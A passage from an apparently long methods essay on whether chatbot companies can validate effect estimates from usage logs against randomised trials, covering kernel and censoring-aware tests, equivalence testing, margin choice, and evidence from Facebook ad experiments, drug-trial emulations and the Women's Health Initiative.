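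M² = ¼ × (2 × 2) + ¼ × (−2 × −2) = 2

The result depends on how well the kernel separates the groups. If it assigns a similarity of r to two people in different groups, the mixed pairs contribute −2r and M² is 2(1 − r). M² is therefore 1 when r is 0.5. When r is 1, the kernel doesn't separate the groups at all, so the test reduces to comparing averages and M² is 0.

In theory, M² is zero only if the studies agree everywhere, provided that the kernel is rich enough. The Gaussian kernel meets Muandet and colleagues' condition for this, but polynomial kernels don't, because they compare only a finite number of moments. Hussain and colleagues used a polynomial kernel of order 3, which was among the best for them in practice, but it can't detect some disagreements. Suppose the only characteristic is age, in five equally large groups coded −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the log's effects differ from the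 trial's by 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1 days. These differences average zero, even when multiplied by any polynomial in age up to order 3. M² is therefore exactly zero, despite an error of six days in the middle group. Such a specific pattern is unlikely to occur by accident, but an analyst with plenty of data has little reason to use a kernel that can miss it.

### How large a statistic is too large

Even if the two studies agree, M̂² will rarely be exactly zero. Hussain and colleagues set out how it behaves as the number of people, n, grows. When the studies agree,

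n × M̂² → λ₁(Z₁² − 1) + λ₂(Z₂² − 1) + …

where the Zs are independent standard normal variables and the λs depend on the kernel and on how much the signals vary. This distribution is centred on zero and its spread doesn't depend on n. When the studies disagree, M̂² settles down to the true M², with an error that follows a normal distribution and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Since M² is then positive, n × M̂² keeps growing, and with enough data the analyst will detect any fixed disagreement that the kernel can register.

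If the signals in the example of work and company users have a standard deviation of 20 days within each group, there are two λs, both about 200. When the studies agree, n × M̂² exceeds roughly 800 in only 5% of samples. When they disagree by plus and minus two days, n × M̂² averages 2n. In a sample of 100 people that average is 200, well below 800, so the analyst will usually miss the disagreement. In a sample of 1,000 it is 2,000, and she will usually find it.

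With real data the λs are unknown, so the analyst simulates the threshold with a bootstrap. She draws n people at random from her sample, putting each one back before the next draw, and counts how often she drew each person, wᵢ. She then replaces every signal ψᵢ with (wᵢ − 1)ψᵢ and recomputes the statistic:

M̂²_boot = 1/n² × Σ (wᵢ − 1)ψᵢ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) (wⱼ − 1)ψⱼ, summed over i ≠ j

The multipliers average zero, so they break up any tendency for similar people to have signals of the same sign while roughly preserving how much the signals vary. Repeating this shows how large the statistic gets by chance. Hussain and colleagues and Demirel and colleagues both use 100 repetitions and calculate

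p = (number of repetitions with M̂²_boot ≥ M̂², plus 1) / 101

At the usual 5% level, the analyst rejects agreement if no more than four of the 100 simulated values reach the real one.

The bootstrap treats the signals as known, although they depend on fitted models. Muandet and colleagues assume that the analyst fitted these models on separate data. Hussain and colleagues approximate this by splitting the sample into three parts and computing the signals in each part with models fitted to the other two. This prevents a person's own noise from influencing the models used to compute their signal, but any errors in the models remain. Because the bootstrap repetitions don't refit the models, Hussain and colleagues expected slightly too many rejections in small samples.

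*Kernel Minimum Distance Estimation and Testing with Conditional Moment Restrictions* (Li, Lu and Song, 2026) adjusts the kernel so that the test accounts for error in the estimated parameters. The method estimates those parameters by minimising the kernel statistic itself, so using it with the survival models in the CDR signal would require extending it.

The test's null hypothesis is that the two studies' effects are exactly equal. In a very large sample, a difference of a few minutes could lead to rejection even though it is too small to matter. *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups* (2024) offers a test of whether the effects differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

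When the analyst does reject, she can find out where the studies disagree. The weights that maximise the disagreement form the witness function, which she estimates at any x by averaging everyone's signals, weighted by their similarity to x:

f*(x) ∝ 1/n × Σ ψᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

In the example, the witness function is positive for work users and equally negative for company users. Demirel and colleagues tried it on simulated data with ten characteristics, three of which affected the treated outcome differently in the trial and the observational data. The function varied most strongly with those three, but the ten characteristics were independent by design, and correlated ones are harder to tell apart. If the cause is an unmeasured confounder, the witness function can reveal it only through measured characteristics correlated with it. But as Demirel and colleagues note, if those characteristics were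 good stand-ins for the confounder, adjusting for them would already have removed much of the bias.

### Global censoring

Everything so far assumes independent censoring. Under outcome-dependent censoring, the CDR signal no longer gives the right effect in either study. Demirel and colleagues prove that an analyst may still be able to use the same test, as long as the losses follow the same pattern in both. This is global censoring:

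C ⊥ S | Y, X, A

Among people with the same characteristics, treatment and true leaving time, the time when observation stops has the same distribution in the trial and in the log. This stopping time can depend on the true leaving time to any degree.

To see why this is enough, split the joint distribution of leaving and censoring times into two factors:

P(Y, C | X, A, S) = P(C | Y, X, A, S) × P(Y | X, A, S)

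Under global censoring, the factor for C is the same in both studies. Under internal validity and the strong form of external validity, Y(a) ⊥ S | X, the factor for Y is also the same. People with the same X and the same treatment therefore produce the same distribution of records in the trial and the log, including the share censored on each day. If an analyst computes a quantity from those records in the same way in both studies, it will have the same average and the same bias, so the bias cancels when she subtracts one study's effect from the other's. She still needs the right probabilities of study membership and treatment, because an error in the log's treatment model may have no matching error in the trial to cancel it.

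In the earlier example of outcome-dependent losses, the company was more likely to lose track of users who were about to leave, and it estimated an effect of 6.25 days when the true effect was 5. If these users are in both the trial and the log, and the company loses track of them in the same way in each, both estimates will be 6.25 days. The difference is zero, so the test correctly finds no violation of the validity assumptions, although both estimates are 1.25 days too high.

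The argument doesn't depend on the CDR signal. Demirel and colleagues show that under global censoring an analyst could even use the censoring times as outcomes, although this badly distorts the comparison when censoring is independent but differs between the studies. The CDR signal works under either kind of censoring, so the analyst doesn't have to know which kind she has. If neither assumption holds, the test may reject only because of how people dropped out. That is a real possibility for chatbots, since trials pay participants to stay in touch and nobody pays the users recorded in logs to do so.

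### What has to match between the studies

Under global censoring, people may leave for reasons tied to the outcome, but the test requires a stronger form of external validity. Demirel and colleagues prove in their first proposition that under independent censoring the weaker form is still enough, which requires the conditional effects to match but not the baselines.

The second proposition shows that under global censoring, even equal average outcomes in each arm are not enough. The whole distribution of leaving times has to match, because which users are lost depends on when they would have left.

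In a modified version of the memory-feature example, the trial is unchanged, and treated users who stay past day 20 leave on day 25 or day 35 in equal numbers. In the log, they all leave on day 30. Both studies still have a treated average of 20 days and a true effect of 5 days. Both also lose 80% of those who would leave on day 25, 60% of those who would leave on day 30 and 40% of those who would leave on day 35. The trial still gives an estimate of 6.25 days. In the log, everyone who stays past day 20 has the same chance of being lost, so the weights correct for the losses and the estimate is 5 days. Because the estimates differ by 1.25 days, an analyst with enough data will reject the log even though its estimate is exactly right.

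Demirel and colleagues show this with a more extreme example. The average time is 3 without treatment and 4 with it in both studies, but the times are spread differently around those averages, and observation stops at 0.5 for anyone whose time would exceed 3.5. If the censoring times are treated as outcomes, the effect appears to be −0.1 in the trial and about −1.08 in the observational data, although the true effect is +1 in both.

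An analyst who relies on global censoring therefore can't ignore baseline differences in how long trial volunteers and ordinary users stay. If the volunteers simply tend to stay longer, she may reject the log even when the feature has the same effect on everyone.

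## What comparisons of trials and observational data have found

Demirel and colleagues simulated studies with known flaws to measure how often the test is wrong. They used real data on ten characteristics, such as birth weight and the mother's age, of 985 premature infants from a trial of home visits. They then simulated who received treatment, how long each infant went before the event of interest, and when observation stopped.

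The simulated trial always had 985 participants. The observational study had either 985 or 2,955 (three copies of the same infants' characteristics). The researchers ran each setting 40 times, using a test that should reject a valid study in 5% of runs.

### How often the test is right in simulations

The table shows the share of runs in which each of four versions of the test rejected the observational study. Censoring was independent in all runs. The first figure in each cell is for the smaller observational sample and the second is for the larger one.

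| Setting | Drop censored people | Use censoring times as outcomes | IPCW | CDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 90%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 2.5% |
| Effects differ slightly between studies | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 20%, 30% |
| Effects differ a lot | 0%, 2.5% | 12.5%, 35% | 42.5%, 92.5% | 90%, 97.5% |
| Mild hidden confounding | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 2.5%, 5% | 27.5%, 42.5% |
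| Strong hidden confounding | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 82.5%, 95% | 80%, 85% |

The first two methods ignore censoring, and their results are almost useless. Dropping the censored people almost never led to rejection when the two studies' effects really differed. Demirel and colleagues suggest that the error from mishandling censoring may have cancelled part of the real difference, though noisy estimates could also have contributed. These methods always rejected the confounded studies, but rejected the sound ones nearly as often.

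To create hidden confounding, the researchers made treatment in the observational study depend partly on the infant's sex, then left sex out of the analysis. In the mild version, sex had a coefficient of 1. If sex was coded as 0 or 1, one sex had about 2.7 times the other's odds of treatment. The CDR test missed this confounding in more than half of the runs. In the strong version, the coefficient was 2.5 and the odds differed by a factor of about 12. The test still missed the confounding in 15% to 20% of runs.

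The CDR signal's main advantage over plain IPCW is that it detects smaller violations, which IPCW almost always missed. When confounding was strong, IPCW did at least as well.

Forty runs estimate these rates only roughly, since each run changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points. One false rejection in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, so the simulations don't establish that the CDR test's false rejection rate is within its 5% limit. The rise from 27.5% to 42.5% for mild confounding comes from six extra rejections. A gap that large would appear about 15% of the time even if observational sample size made no difference.

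A larger observational sample can't make the comparison much more precise if the trial stays the same size. If the two studies start with the same number of people and are equally noisy per person, tripling the observational sample reduces the standard error of the difference between their estimates by only 18%. Even an infinitely large sample would reduce it by only 29%. A chatbot company with 1,000 people in its trial therefore can't make up for the trial's small size by adding millions of users from its logs.

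These simulations also gave the test an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, because Demirel and colleagues knew how they had generated the data and could fit models of the right form. Separately, they gave the test a badly wrong model of the outcome times but the exact censoring and treatment probabilities, and then did the reverse. In both cases, the test never rejected a valid study and detected differences in effects about as often as before. This supports the claim of double robustness, but an analyst with real logs may well have both sets of models wrong.

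The researchers also simulated global censoring, in which observation stopped early whenever someone's true time exceeded a threshold, with the same rule in both studies. As the theory predicts, all the methods, including those that ignored censoring, rejected few valid studies. The methods that relied only on weighting made the fewest false rejections but were worse at detecting real violations. None of the simulations covered losses that depend on the outcome and follow different rules in the two studies.

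### A medical disagreement that researchers already knew about

Demirel and colleagues then applied the test to the Women's Health Initiative, a US study of postmenopausal women that began in the early 1990s. It included a randomised trial of combined hormone therapy and an observational study of women who had chosen for themselves whether to take hormones.

Observational studies and trials of hormone therapy were already known to conflict. Earlier observational studies had suggested that the therapy protected women against heart disease, but in 2002 the Women's Health Initiative researchers stopped their combined-hormone trial early because the treated women had more heart disease, strokes, blood clots and breast cancer.

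Confounding is one explanation, since women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and better off to begin with. Another is timing. The risk to the heart appears highest soon after a woman starts treatment, but many hormone users in the observational study had already taken hormones for years when they joined, so women who had a heart attack soon after starting were less likely to be included. In 2005, Ross Prentice and colleagues compared the initiative's trial with its observational study and found that the heart-disease estimates became much more similar once they accounted for confounding and time since starting. A survey of people who have used a chatbot for more than a month is also less likely to include those harmed soon after they started.

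In their own analysis, Demirel and colleagues looked at the time until the first of several events, including heart failure, cancer and death, over seven years. They condensed 954 measured characteristics into 350 combinations that kept 90% of the variation. They split the data into ten parts and tested each part using models fitted to the other nine.

The CDR test rejected agreement in six of the ten folds. The researchers then added selection bias by removing 10% of the women in the trial's control group who had experienced an event, which made hormones look more harmful in the trial. The test now rejected agreement in nine folds, and in nine again when they removed 25%. A doubly robust method that used censoring times as outcomes rejected less often after both removals, even though they had made the disagreement worse. It rejected in five folds before the change, two after the first removal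 and four after the second.

These results are encouraging because the CDR test detected a disagreement that researchers had good reason to expect. But the increase from six to nine is only three tests, and the folds aren't independent because their models share most of their data. The right answer is also unknown here, unlike in the simulations. Some rejections could come from badly fitted survival models or from differences in how women left the two studies. Demirel and colleagues do not try to separate these causes.

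### What Facebook's advertising experiments found

Comparisons in advertising are much larger, and their data resemble a chatbot company's logs. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) studied 15 campaigns that Facebook had run as randomised trials in 2015. Facebook never showed a campaign's ads to its control group. Only some people in the test group saw them, depending on how much they used Facebook and which ads its system chose for them.

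The researchers could therefore estimate each campaign's effect in two ways. They first compared the whole test group with the control group, as in any trial. Then they ignored the control group and compared people in the test group who had seen the ads with people who hadn't, which is the only comparison a company could make without an experiment.

One retailer's campaign shows how far apart the two estimates can be. Its trial included 25.5 million people, and 37% of the test group saw the ads. In the test group, 0.045% of people bought something, compared with 0.033% of the control group. (The researchers multiplied all purchase rates by a secret constant, which doesn't affect the ratios.) The difference of 0.012 percentage points came entirely from the 37% who saw the ads, so the effect on those people was

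0.012 / 0.37 ≈ 0.033 percentage points

People who saw the ads bought at a rate of 0.079%. Without the ads, their rate would have been about 0.046%, so the ads increased their purchases by 73%.

People in the test group who hadn't seen the ads bought at a rate of only 0.025%. An analyst who compared the two groups directly would conclude that the ads had increased purchases by 216%, about three times the true figure. The observed gap splits into an effect and a bias, as in the equation for heavy and light chatbot users:

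0.079 − 0.025 = (0.079 − 0.046) + (0.046 − 0.025)

The second bracket is the confounding. Even without the campaign, people who saw the ads would have bought nearly twice as often as people who didn't.

In another campaign, only 6.6% of the test group saw the ads, and those who did bought about 40 times as often as everyone else. According to the trial, the ads increased their purchases by 2.4%, which could have been due to chance.

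Gordon and colleagues tried to remove the bias with several standard methods, including matching people with similar characteristics. In half of the studies, the estimated increase in purchases was still wrong by a factor of three, whichever method they used. The estimates were usually too high but sometimes much too low.

Before matching, people who saw the retailer's ads were older than those who didn't, more likely to be women and more likely to be married. After matching, the two groups were almost identical on nearly everything the researchers had measured. Matched groups in a chatbot study could look just as similar and still differ in how lonely they were, if the study didn't measure loneliness.

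The researchers also calculated how informative a missing characteristic would have to be to explain the remaining error. For some campaigns, it would have to be more informative than all the characteristics in their data combined.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), a larger study, tested whether more data and newer methods would solve the problem. It analysed 663 Facebook experiments using more than 5,000 characteristics per user, including past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of how likely each person was to respond. Many experiments measured more than one outcome, so there were 1,673 comparisons. The study tested two methods. The first matched people by their estimated probability of seeing the ads. The second, double machine learning, uses predictions of both exposure and outcomes, much as the CDR test's signal for the log does when nobody drops out.

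| Outcome | Median increase in the trials | Median estimate, double machine learning | Median estimate, matching | Median error, double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 points |
| Middle step, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 points |
| Purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 points |

The last column gives the typical gap between the two estimates for the same campaign, in percentage points. For purchases, this gap was more than ten times the typical effect.

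Estimates from double machine learning differed from the trial's by a statistically significant amount in 75% of the comparisons, and estimates from matching did in 89%. A typical experiment included millions of people, so even a small difference could be statistically significant, but most of these errors were far too large to dismiss for that reason.

Adjusting with either double machine learning or matching still improved on the raw comparison in about four fifths of cases or more. Double machine learning removed at least 80% of the bias in 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the outcome, while matching did so in at most 15%.

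Gordon and colleagues attribute the failures more to the data than to the methods. Facebook chose ads through a rapid series of auctions and didn't keep most of the information that decided each one. The estimates were somewhat better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before. The researchers suspect that targeting previous customers adds further confounding.

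These comparisons were in one respect easier than comparing a chatbot trial with a log, because both estimates came from the same experiment, with the same ads and the same measure of purchases. Differences between volunteers and ordinary users therefore can't explain the errors. Facebook also required people to log in, so it could follow them across devices. The errors therefore come mainly from confounding, even though Facebook's records were far more detailed than the surveys of chatbot users.

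### A case where adjustment nearly worked

Another Facebook experiment gave a more hopeful result. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, asked how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing a friend share it. Facebook withheld friends' posts sharing the link for a small, randomly chosen percentage of user-link pairs.

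People who saw a friend's post about a link shared the link 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% for people from whom Facebook had withheld the post, so seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely. For the observational estimate, Eckles and Bakshy replaced this randomised control group with people who hadn't come across a friend's post about the link. The raw comparison gave a ratio of 28.5, 320% too high. Friends tend to have similar interests, so many of the people who saw the post might have found and shared the link anyway.

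How much adjustment helped depended on the characteristics available:

| What the analysis adjusted for | Estimated ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 | 320% too high |
| Age and gender | 22.5 | 231% too high |
| Age and gender, plus past sharing from the same website | 8.9 | 31% too high |
| All 3,719 measures, including past sharing from every website | 7.4 | less than 10% too high |

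Most of the improvement from adjustment came from a single measure, how often the person had already shared links from the same website. Without it, the model that included past sharing from the 3,703 other websites still gave a ratio of 11.6, about 71% too high. But the adjustments barely helped for websites that few people had shared from before the experiment, because there was little past behaviour to adjust for.

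For a study of loneliness, the equivalent of past sharing would be how lonely each person was before using the chatbot. Usage logs don't normally contain this. They do record past use, which may help in a study of retention, but new users and newly launched features, like the unpopular websites, have no history.

The size of the effect also helps explain why this study came so close while the advertising studies didn't. Its best estimate was almost 10% above the true ratio of 6.8, which hardly matters for an effect that large. But if an ad really increases purchases by 5%, a ratio of 1.05, an estimate 10% too high would be about 1.15, making the increase look three times as large as it is. Chatbots' measured effects on wellbeing are mostly small, so an observational estimate would need to be far more accurate than Eckles and Bakshy's to be of much use.

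### Emulating drug trials

Medical researchers have had more success, at least with carefully chosen questions. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), Shirley Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using US insurance claims, following the target trial approach as closely as the data allowed.

The correlation between the emulations' results and the trials' was 0.82. In a later analysis of the same results, it was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could copy most closely and 0.53 for the other 16. A high correlation doesn't mean that the estimates are equal, because estimates that were all double the trials' would still correlate perfectly with them. But the difference between the two groups suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the emulations and the trials were designed to answer slightly different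 questions.

*Design differences explain variation in results*, an exploratory follow-up to the project, concludes that differences in design between the trials and the observational studies emulating them explain variation in their results. For example, it is hard to use insurance claims to emulate a trial in which treatment starts in hospital, because claims often don't show which drugs a patient received there.

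The 32 trials are not a random sample of medical questions. The researchers selected trials whose main outcome, treatments and entry rules they could measure in insurance claims. An insurer has a record of a heart attack because it was billed for the treatment, but a chatbot company has no comparable record of its users' loneliness.

Broader reviews also find fairly good agreement. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a systematic review, found no significant difference between the emulation and the trial in 79% of comparisons. By a stricter standard, the emulation's estimate fell within the trial's margin of error in 69% of comparisons.

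The review also cites a less favourable result from Hemkens and colleagues, who looked only at observational studies published before the corresponding trials. Across 16 comparisons of effects on mortality, the observational studies made treatments look 31% better on average than the trials did (95% confidence interval 3% to 65%). These studies may have used weaker designs than recent emulations, but researchers who already know a trial's result can also adjust their analysis, even unintentionally, until it roughly matches that result. A chatbot company could prevent this by committing to its analysis of the logs before anyone sees the trial's results.

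### Voice and text on ChatGPT

No study has yet run the censoring-aware test on a chatbot's effects. The closest is an informal comparison by Phang and colleagues, who had both platform data and a trial in which they assigned people to text or voice.

The researchers applied 25 automated classifiers to 398,707 conversations on the platform from October and November 2024. Each classifier looked for one emotional cue, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Most of them detected their cue 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. This difference does not by itself show that talking aloud makes people more emotional with a chatbot.

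When the researchers assigned people to voice in the trial, they found no clear increase in the emotional cues in users' messages. Phang and colleagues infer that the difference on the platform comes largely from self-selection, because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

This is probably at least part of the explanation, but other differences between the two sources could also contribute. Trial participants were asked to use the chatbot daily, and many were told what to talk about, while people on the platform used it when and how they liked. Voice might also make conversations more emotional only for people who enjoy talking aloud, who would be more common among voice users on the platform than in a trial that assigned voice at random. The trial's average would then understate the real effect of voice on the people who choose it.

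The way the classifiers count cues may also inflate the difference on the platform. A conversation counts if even one message contains the cue, so longer conversations have more chances to qualify. Suppose every message has a 1% chance of containing a cue, whether someone types it or says it. About 5% of 5-message conversations would then count, compared with 26% of 30-message conversations, even though the messages are equally emotional. Phang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report a separate analysis that adjusts for length.

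The comparison is also far from a formal test. The observational estimate is a ratio of raw frequencies across conversations, with no adjustment for who was speaking, so a few very talkative users could influence it heavily. The trial's analysis included only 39% of its participants.

Even a formal test on these data would not measure wellbeing, because the outcome is what people say to the chatbot. Someone who tells it about a break-up may feel better or worse afterwards, and the classifier records the same cue either way. The trial's loneliness scores are another reason not to treat cues as a substitute for wellbeing. Its voice groups finished slightly less lonely than its text group, whereas an analyst who took the emotional cues on the platform as signs of loneliness would have expected them to finish lonelier. However, exclusions could explain a difference that small.

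## Why passing the test does not validate an estimate

When a company runs the censoring-aware test on its logs and a trial, a failure to reject does not mean the trial has confirmed the logs. Demirel and colleagues call their procedure an "equivalence test", and the last step of their algorithm accepts the null hypothesis whenever the data fail to reject it. But the null hypothesis is that the two studies' effects are equal, so the analyst assumes agreement from the start and gives it up only if the data contradict it. Almost any log will therefore pass if the trial is small or noisy enough.

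### Two tests that start from opposite assumptions

A standard equivalence test starts by assuming that the two estimates disagree. The analyst chooses an equivalence margin, δ, which is the largest difference between the estimates that she decides in advance to ignore. Her null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least δ in either direction, and she needs enough evidence to reject it.

The standard method is called two one-sided tests. One tests whether the log's estimate could be too high by δ or more, and the other whether it could be too low by δ or more. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, write the rule in one line. If D is the difference between the estimates and SE is its standard error, the log passes at the 5% level when

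|D| + 1.645 × SE < δ

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests has its own 5% error rate, and the true difference can't be too high and too low at once.

The table compares the two approaches for a loneliness score measured in standard deviations (SD), with a margin of 0.1 SD. Each cell gives the chance that the log passes. The comparison covers only overall averages and assumes the log is so large that only the trial contributes sampling error.

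| Completers per arm | Equality test, log exactly right | Equality test, log wrong by 0.2 SD | Equivalence test, log exactly right | Equivalence test, log wrong by 0.2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| 250 | 95% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 45% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 0% | 87% | 0% |

With 50 completers per arm, a badly wrong estimate from the logs passes the equality test almost as often as a perfect one, so a pass is hardly evidence that the estimate is right. A company that wanted its estimate to pass could run a small trial. Under the equivalence test, a small trial can't produce a pass, so the company has a reason to run a large one.

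The kernel test has a harder task than comparing averages, and in Demirel and colleagues' simulations it missed mild confounding more often than not.

### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose the log's estimate is exactly right and the analyst wants an 80% chance of showing that it is within δ of the truth. If r is the correlation between people's scores at the start and at the end of the trial, and she adjusts for the starting scores, each arm needs

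n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × (1 − r²) / δ²

completers. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level. The 1.282 leaves a 10% chance of missing on each side, which adds up to the 20% chance of failure that she is willing to accept.

With a margin of 0.05 SD, the trial needs about 6,850 users per arm without adjustment, or about 2,470 with adjustment and a correlation of 0.8. These figures are optimistic because they assume the log estimate has no error. If it is off by 0.02 SD, well inside the margin, the chance of passing with 6,850 users per arm drops from 80% to about 54%.

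No chatbot trial described so far is nearly large enough. Zhao and colleagues designed their deactivation trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, and had 263 and 237 people in the two groups at the end. A simple comparison of groups that size has a standard error of about 0.09 SD. For an 80% chance of passing, the margin would have to be at least about 0.26 SD, more than twice the effect on loneliness that they found. With any margin below about 0.15 SD, an estimate from a log could not pass even if it matched the trial's result exactly.

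Adjustment would reduce the smallest workable margin to about 0.16 SD if the correlation were 0.8. Zhao and colleagues' model, which combines several surveys per person, seems to have done slightly better. If their p-value is two-sided, their estimate and p-value imply a standard error of about 0.045, and so a margin of about 0.13 SD. That is still larger than their main result of 0.10.

A large company could run a trial of the right size. If a fifth of the participants dropped out, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial, it would have to enrol about 17,100 people to end up with 6,850 in each arm. At the rates Zhao and colleagues paid, paying the participants would cost at most about $1.1 million.

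### Choosing a margin

A wide margin makes the test easier to pass but can make a pass worthless. Shao and colleagues show this in a different setting, by reanalysing GPT-4's predictions of the results of 156 comparisons from US survey experiments. With a margin of 0.20 SD, 58 of the predictions passed an equivalence test, but in 42 of those cases a prediction of zero effect would also have passed.

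The same thing could happen with a chatbot log. If an analyst set the margin at 0.26 SD for Zhao and colleagues' trial, a guess that giving up AI has no effect on loneliness would pass, because 0.10 + 1.645 × 0.09 is about 0.25, which is within the margin. A company could therefore pass this test without opening its logs. Shao and colleagues recommend reporting, with every equivalence result, the smallest margin at which a prediction of zero would also have passed.

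The best way to choose a margin is probably to start from the decision that depends on it. Suppose a company would withdraw a feature that raised loneliness by 0.10 SD, and the estimate from its log is 0.04 SD. An error of less than 0.06 SD wouldn't change the decision, so 0.06 is a defensible margin, and it requires about 4,760 completers per arm without adjustment. The company can set this margin after seeing the log, but must set it before seeing the trial's results.

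Often nobody can name such a threshold. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that analysts should then report the smallest margin that the data support instead of testing against a fixed one. Under the rule above, that margin is |D| + 1.645 × SE. If an estimate from a log differed from the estimate in Zhao and colleagues' trial by 0.05 SD in a simple comparison, the analyst would report that the two effects are within about 0.20 SD of each other, and readers could judge whether that is close enough.

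The idea goes back to the 1970s, but critics have objected that the test is guaranteed to pass when the margin is chosen this way. Koobs and Koning reply that the margin is still a valid upper limit on the difference, and that a limit is more useful for making a decision than a yes or no at a margin nobody can justify. This seems right for a company weighing several possible actions. The limit is valid only if the analyst fixes the confidence level in advance or uses Koobs and Koning's more conservative method for choosing it afterwards. Drug regulators still expect a fixed margin.

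### When there is too much data

An equality test has the opposite problem in a very large trial, where it can reject an estimate whose bias is too small to matter. Suppose a company runs an A/B test with 100,000 people in each arm, and the estimate from its log overstates the effect on a wellbeing score by 0.02 SD. The standard error is about 0.0045 SD, so the equality test will reject the estimate more than 99% of the time. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 SD will almost always pass it. Both results are correct, but the company probably cares more about the equivalence result.

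*Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) points out that some confounding is likely in any real observational study, so a test for its complete absence is often too strict. In a later paper, *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups*, the same group built a tolerance into a kernel test, which rejects only if, for some kind of person, the two studies differ by more than that tolerance. The analyst searches for a correction to the log's estimates that stays within the tolerance and reconciles them with the trial, and rejects if even the best such correction leaves a disagreement.

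If the test is repeated with larger and larger tolerances, the first tolerance at which it stops rejecting is a lower bound on the log's worst error. The researchers tried this on records of 64,000 customers from an email marketing experiment, after adding errors of known size. The bound stayed close to the true error even when that error affected only about 14% of the customers in the observational data. A test of averages missed much of that error.

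They then compare the lower bound with a critical value, the amount of bias that would explain away the effect in a group of interest. In the Women's Health Initiative, they looked at heart disease among younger women close to menopause, for whom the observational data suggested that hormones were protective. The lower bound of 0.25 was below the critical value of 0.32, so they kept the observational result, although both tests without a tolerance rejected it.

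The researchers note that current medical opinion also holds that hormones reduce the risk of heart disease in these women. But 0.25 is only a lower bound on the bias, which could be larger than 0.32. The rule is also lenient by design. Suppose the effect estimated from a chatbot log is 0.3 SD for every kind of user and is entirely due to confounding. The bias and the critical value are then both 0.3. A valid lower bound exceeds the true bias in at most about 5% of samples, so the company would discard this estimate at most about one time in twenty.

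The test is lenient because its null hypothesis is still that the log is good enough. To validate the log, the analyst would have to swap the hypotheses and start by assuming that the log is too far off for some kind of user. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) works out when a test with a tolerance can be converted into an equivalence test in this way. For conditional effects, there is a fundamental obstacle to this conversion.

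### Why no trial can validate the estimate for every kind of user

Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* that, without further assumptions, no useful test can confirm that the log's error is within some margin for every value of the users' characteristics. A test that wrongly validates logs whose error exceeds the margin at most 5% of the time will also validate perfect logs at most 5% of the time. It therefore does no better than ignoring the data and validating 5% of logs at random. The theorem holds for any margin and any sample size, even if the trial is flawless and external validity holds.

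The proof relies on errors that affect too few users to be likely to show up in the trial. Suppose one log is exactly right for everyone, and a second is wrong by a full standard deviation, but only for people whose accounts are within a few seconds of a certain age. If one user in a million falls in that range, a trial of 1,000 people has about a 0.1% chance of including any of them. The analyst will see the same trial data in both cases at least 99.9% of the time. Her test must validate the second log at most 5% of the time, so it can validate the first at most about 5.1% of the time. Narrowing the range brings this limit as close to 5% as one likes.

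A trial can still falsify an observational estimate, because errors that affect many people show up in its results. But at any given sample size, some errors affect too few people for the test to detect.

The theorem concerns the error at every point of a continuous scale, not the average effect, which the narrow spike in the example barely changes. An analyst can therefore still use two one-sided tests to show that the average effect estimated from the log is close to the trial's, although large errors for different users may cancel out in that average. She can also divide users into a few groups and test each one. *Regression-Based Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Effect Modifiers* (2026), which compares two trials with each other, uses the same logic and declares agreement only if all its equivalence tests pass.

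A trial would need about 41,000 completers per arm, without adjustment, to have an 80% chance of showing that the log's estimate is within 0.05 SD in all of four equally large groups. That is six times as many as it would need for the overall average. It would still not detect errors that cancel within a group.

The other way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to assume that the log's error changes gradually. If the error can't differ much between users aged 30 and 31, then 30-year-olds in the trial also provide evidence about 31-year-olds. Fawkes and colleagues make this assumption by modelling the error as a Gaussian process, a kind of random curve whose values at nearby points are similar. They then calculate a range for the effect at each point.

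In their simulations with 1,000 trial participants and ten characteristics, the 95% ranges contained the true effect only 78.5% of the time, even though the simulated errors came from a Gaussian process, as the method assumes. An analyst with chatbot logs would also have to justify the smoothness assumption from outside the data. The assumption is plausible for a user's age, but much less so for something like account age if the company changed its chatbot overnight.

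### Bounding confounding from below

The same reasoning rules out a useful upper limit on how strong the confounding is. Researchers often measure its strength with a number, Γ, that limits how much an unmeasured trait can change someone's odds of being treated. A value of 1 means no hidden confounding. Suppose 20% of people with certain measured characteristics are heavy chatbot users. If Γ is 2, knowing about a recent break-up, or anything else missing from the log, can at most double or halve the odds that one of these people is a heavy user, so each person's chance of heavy use is between 11% and 33%.

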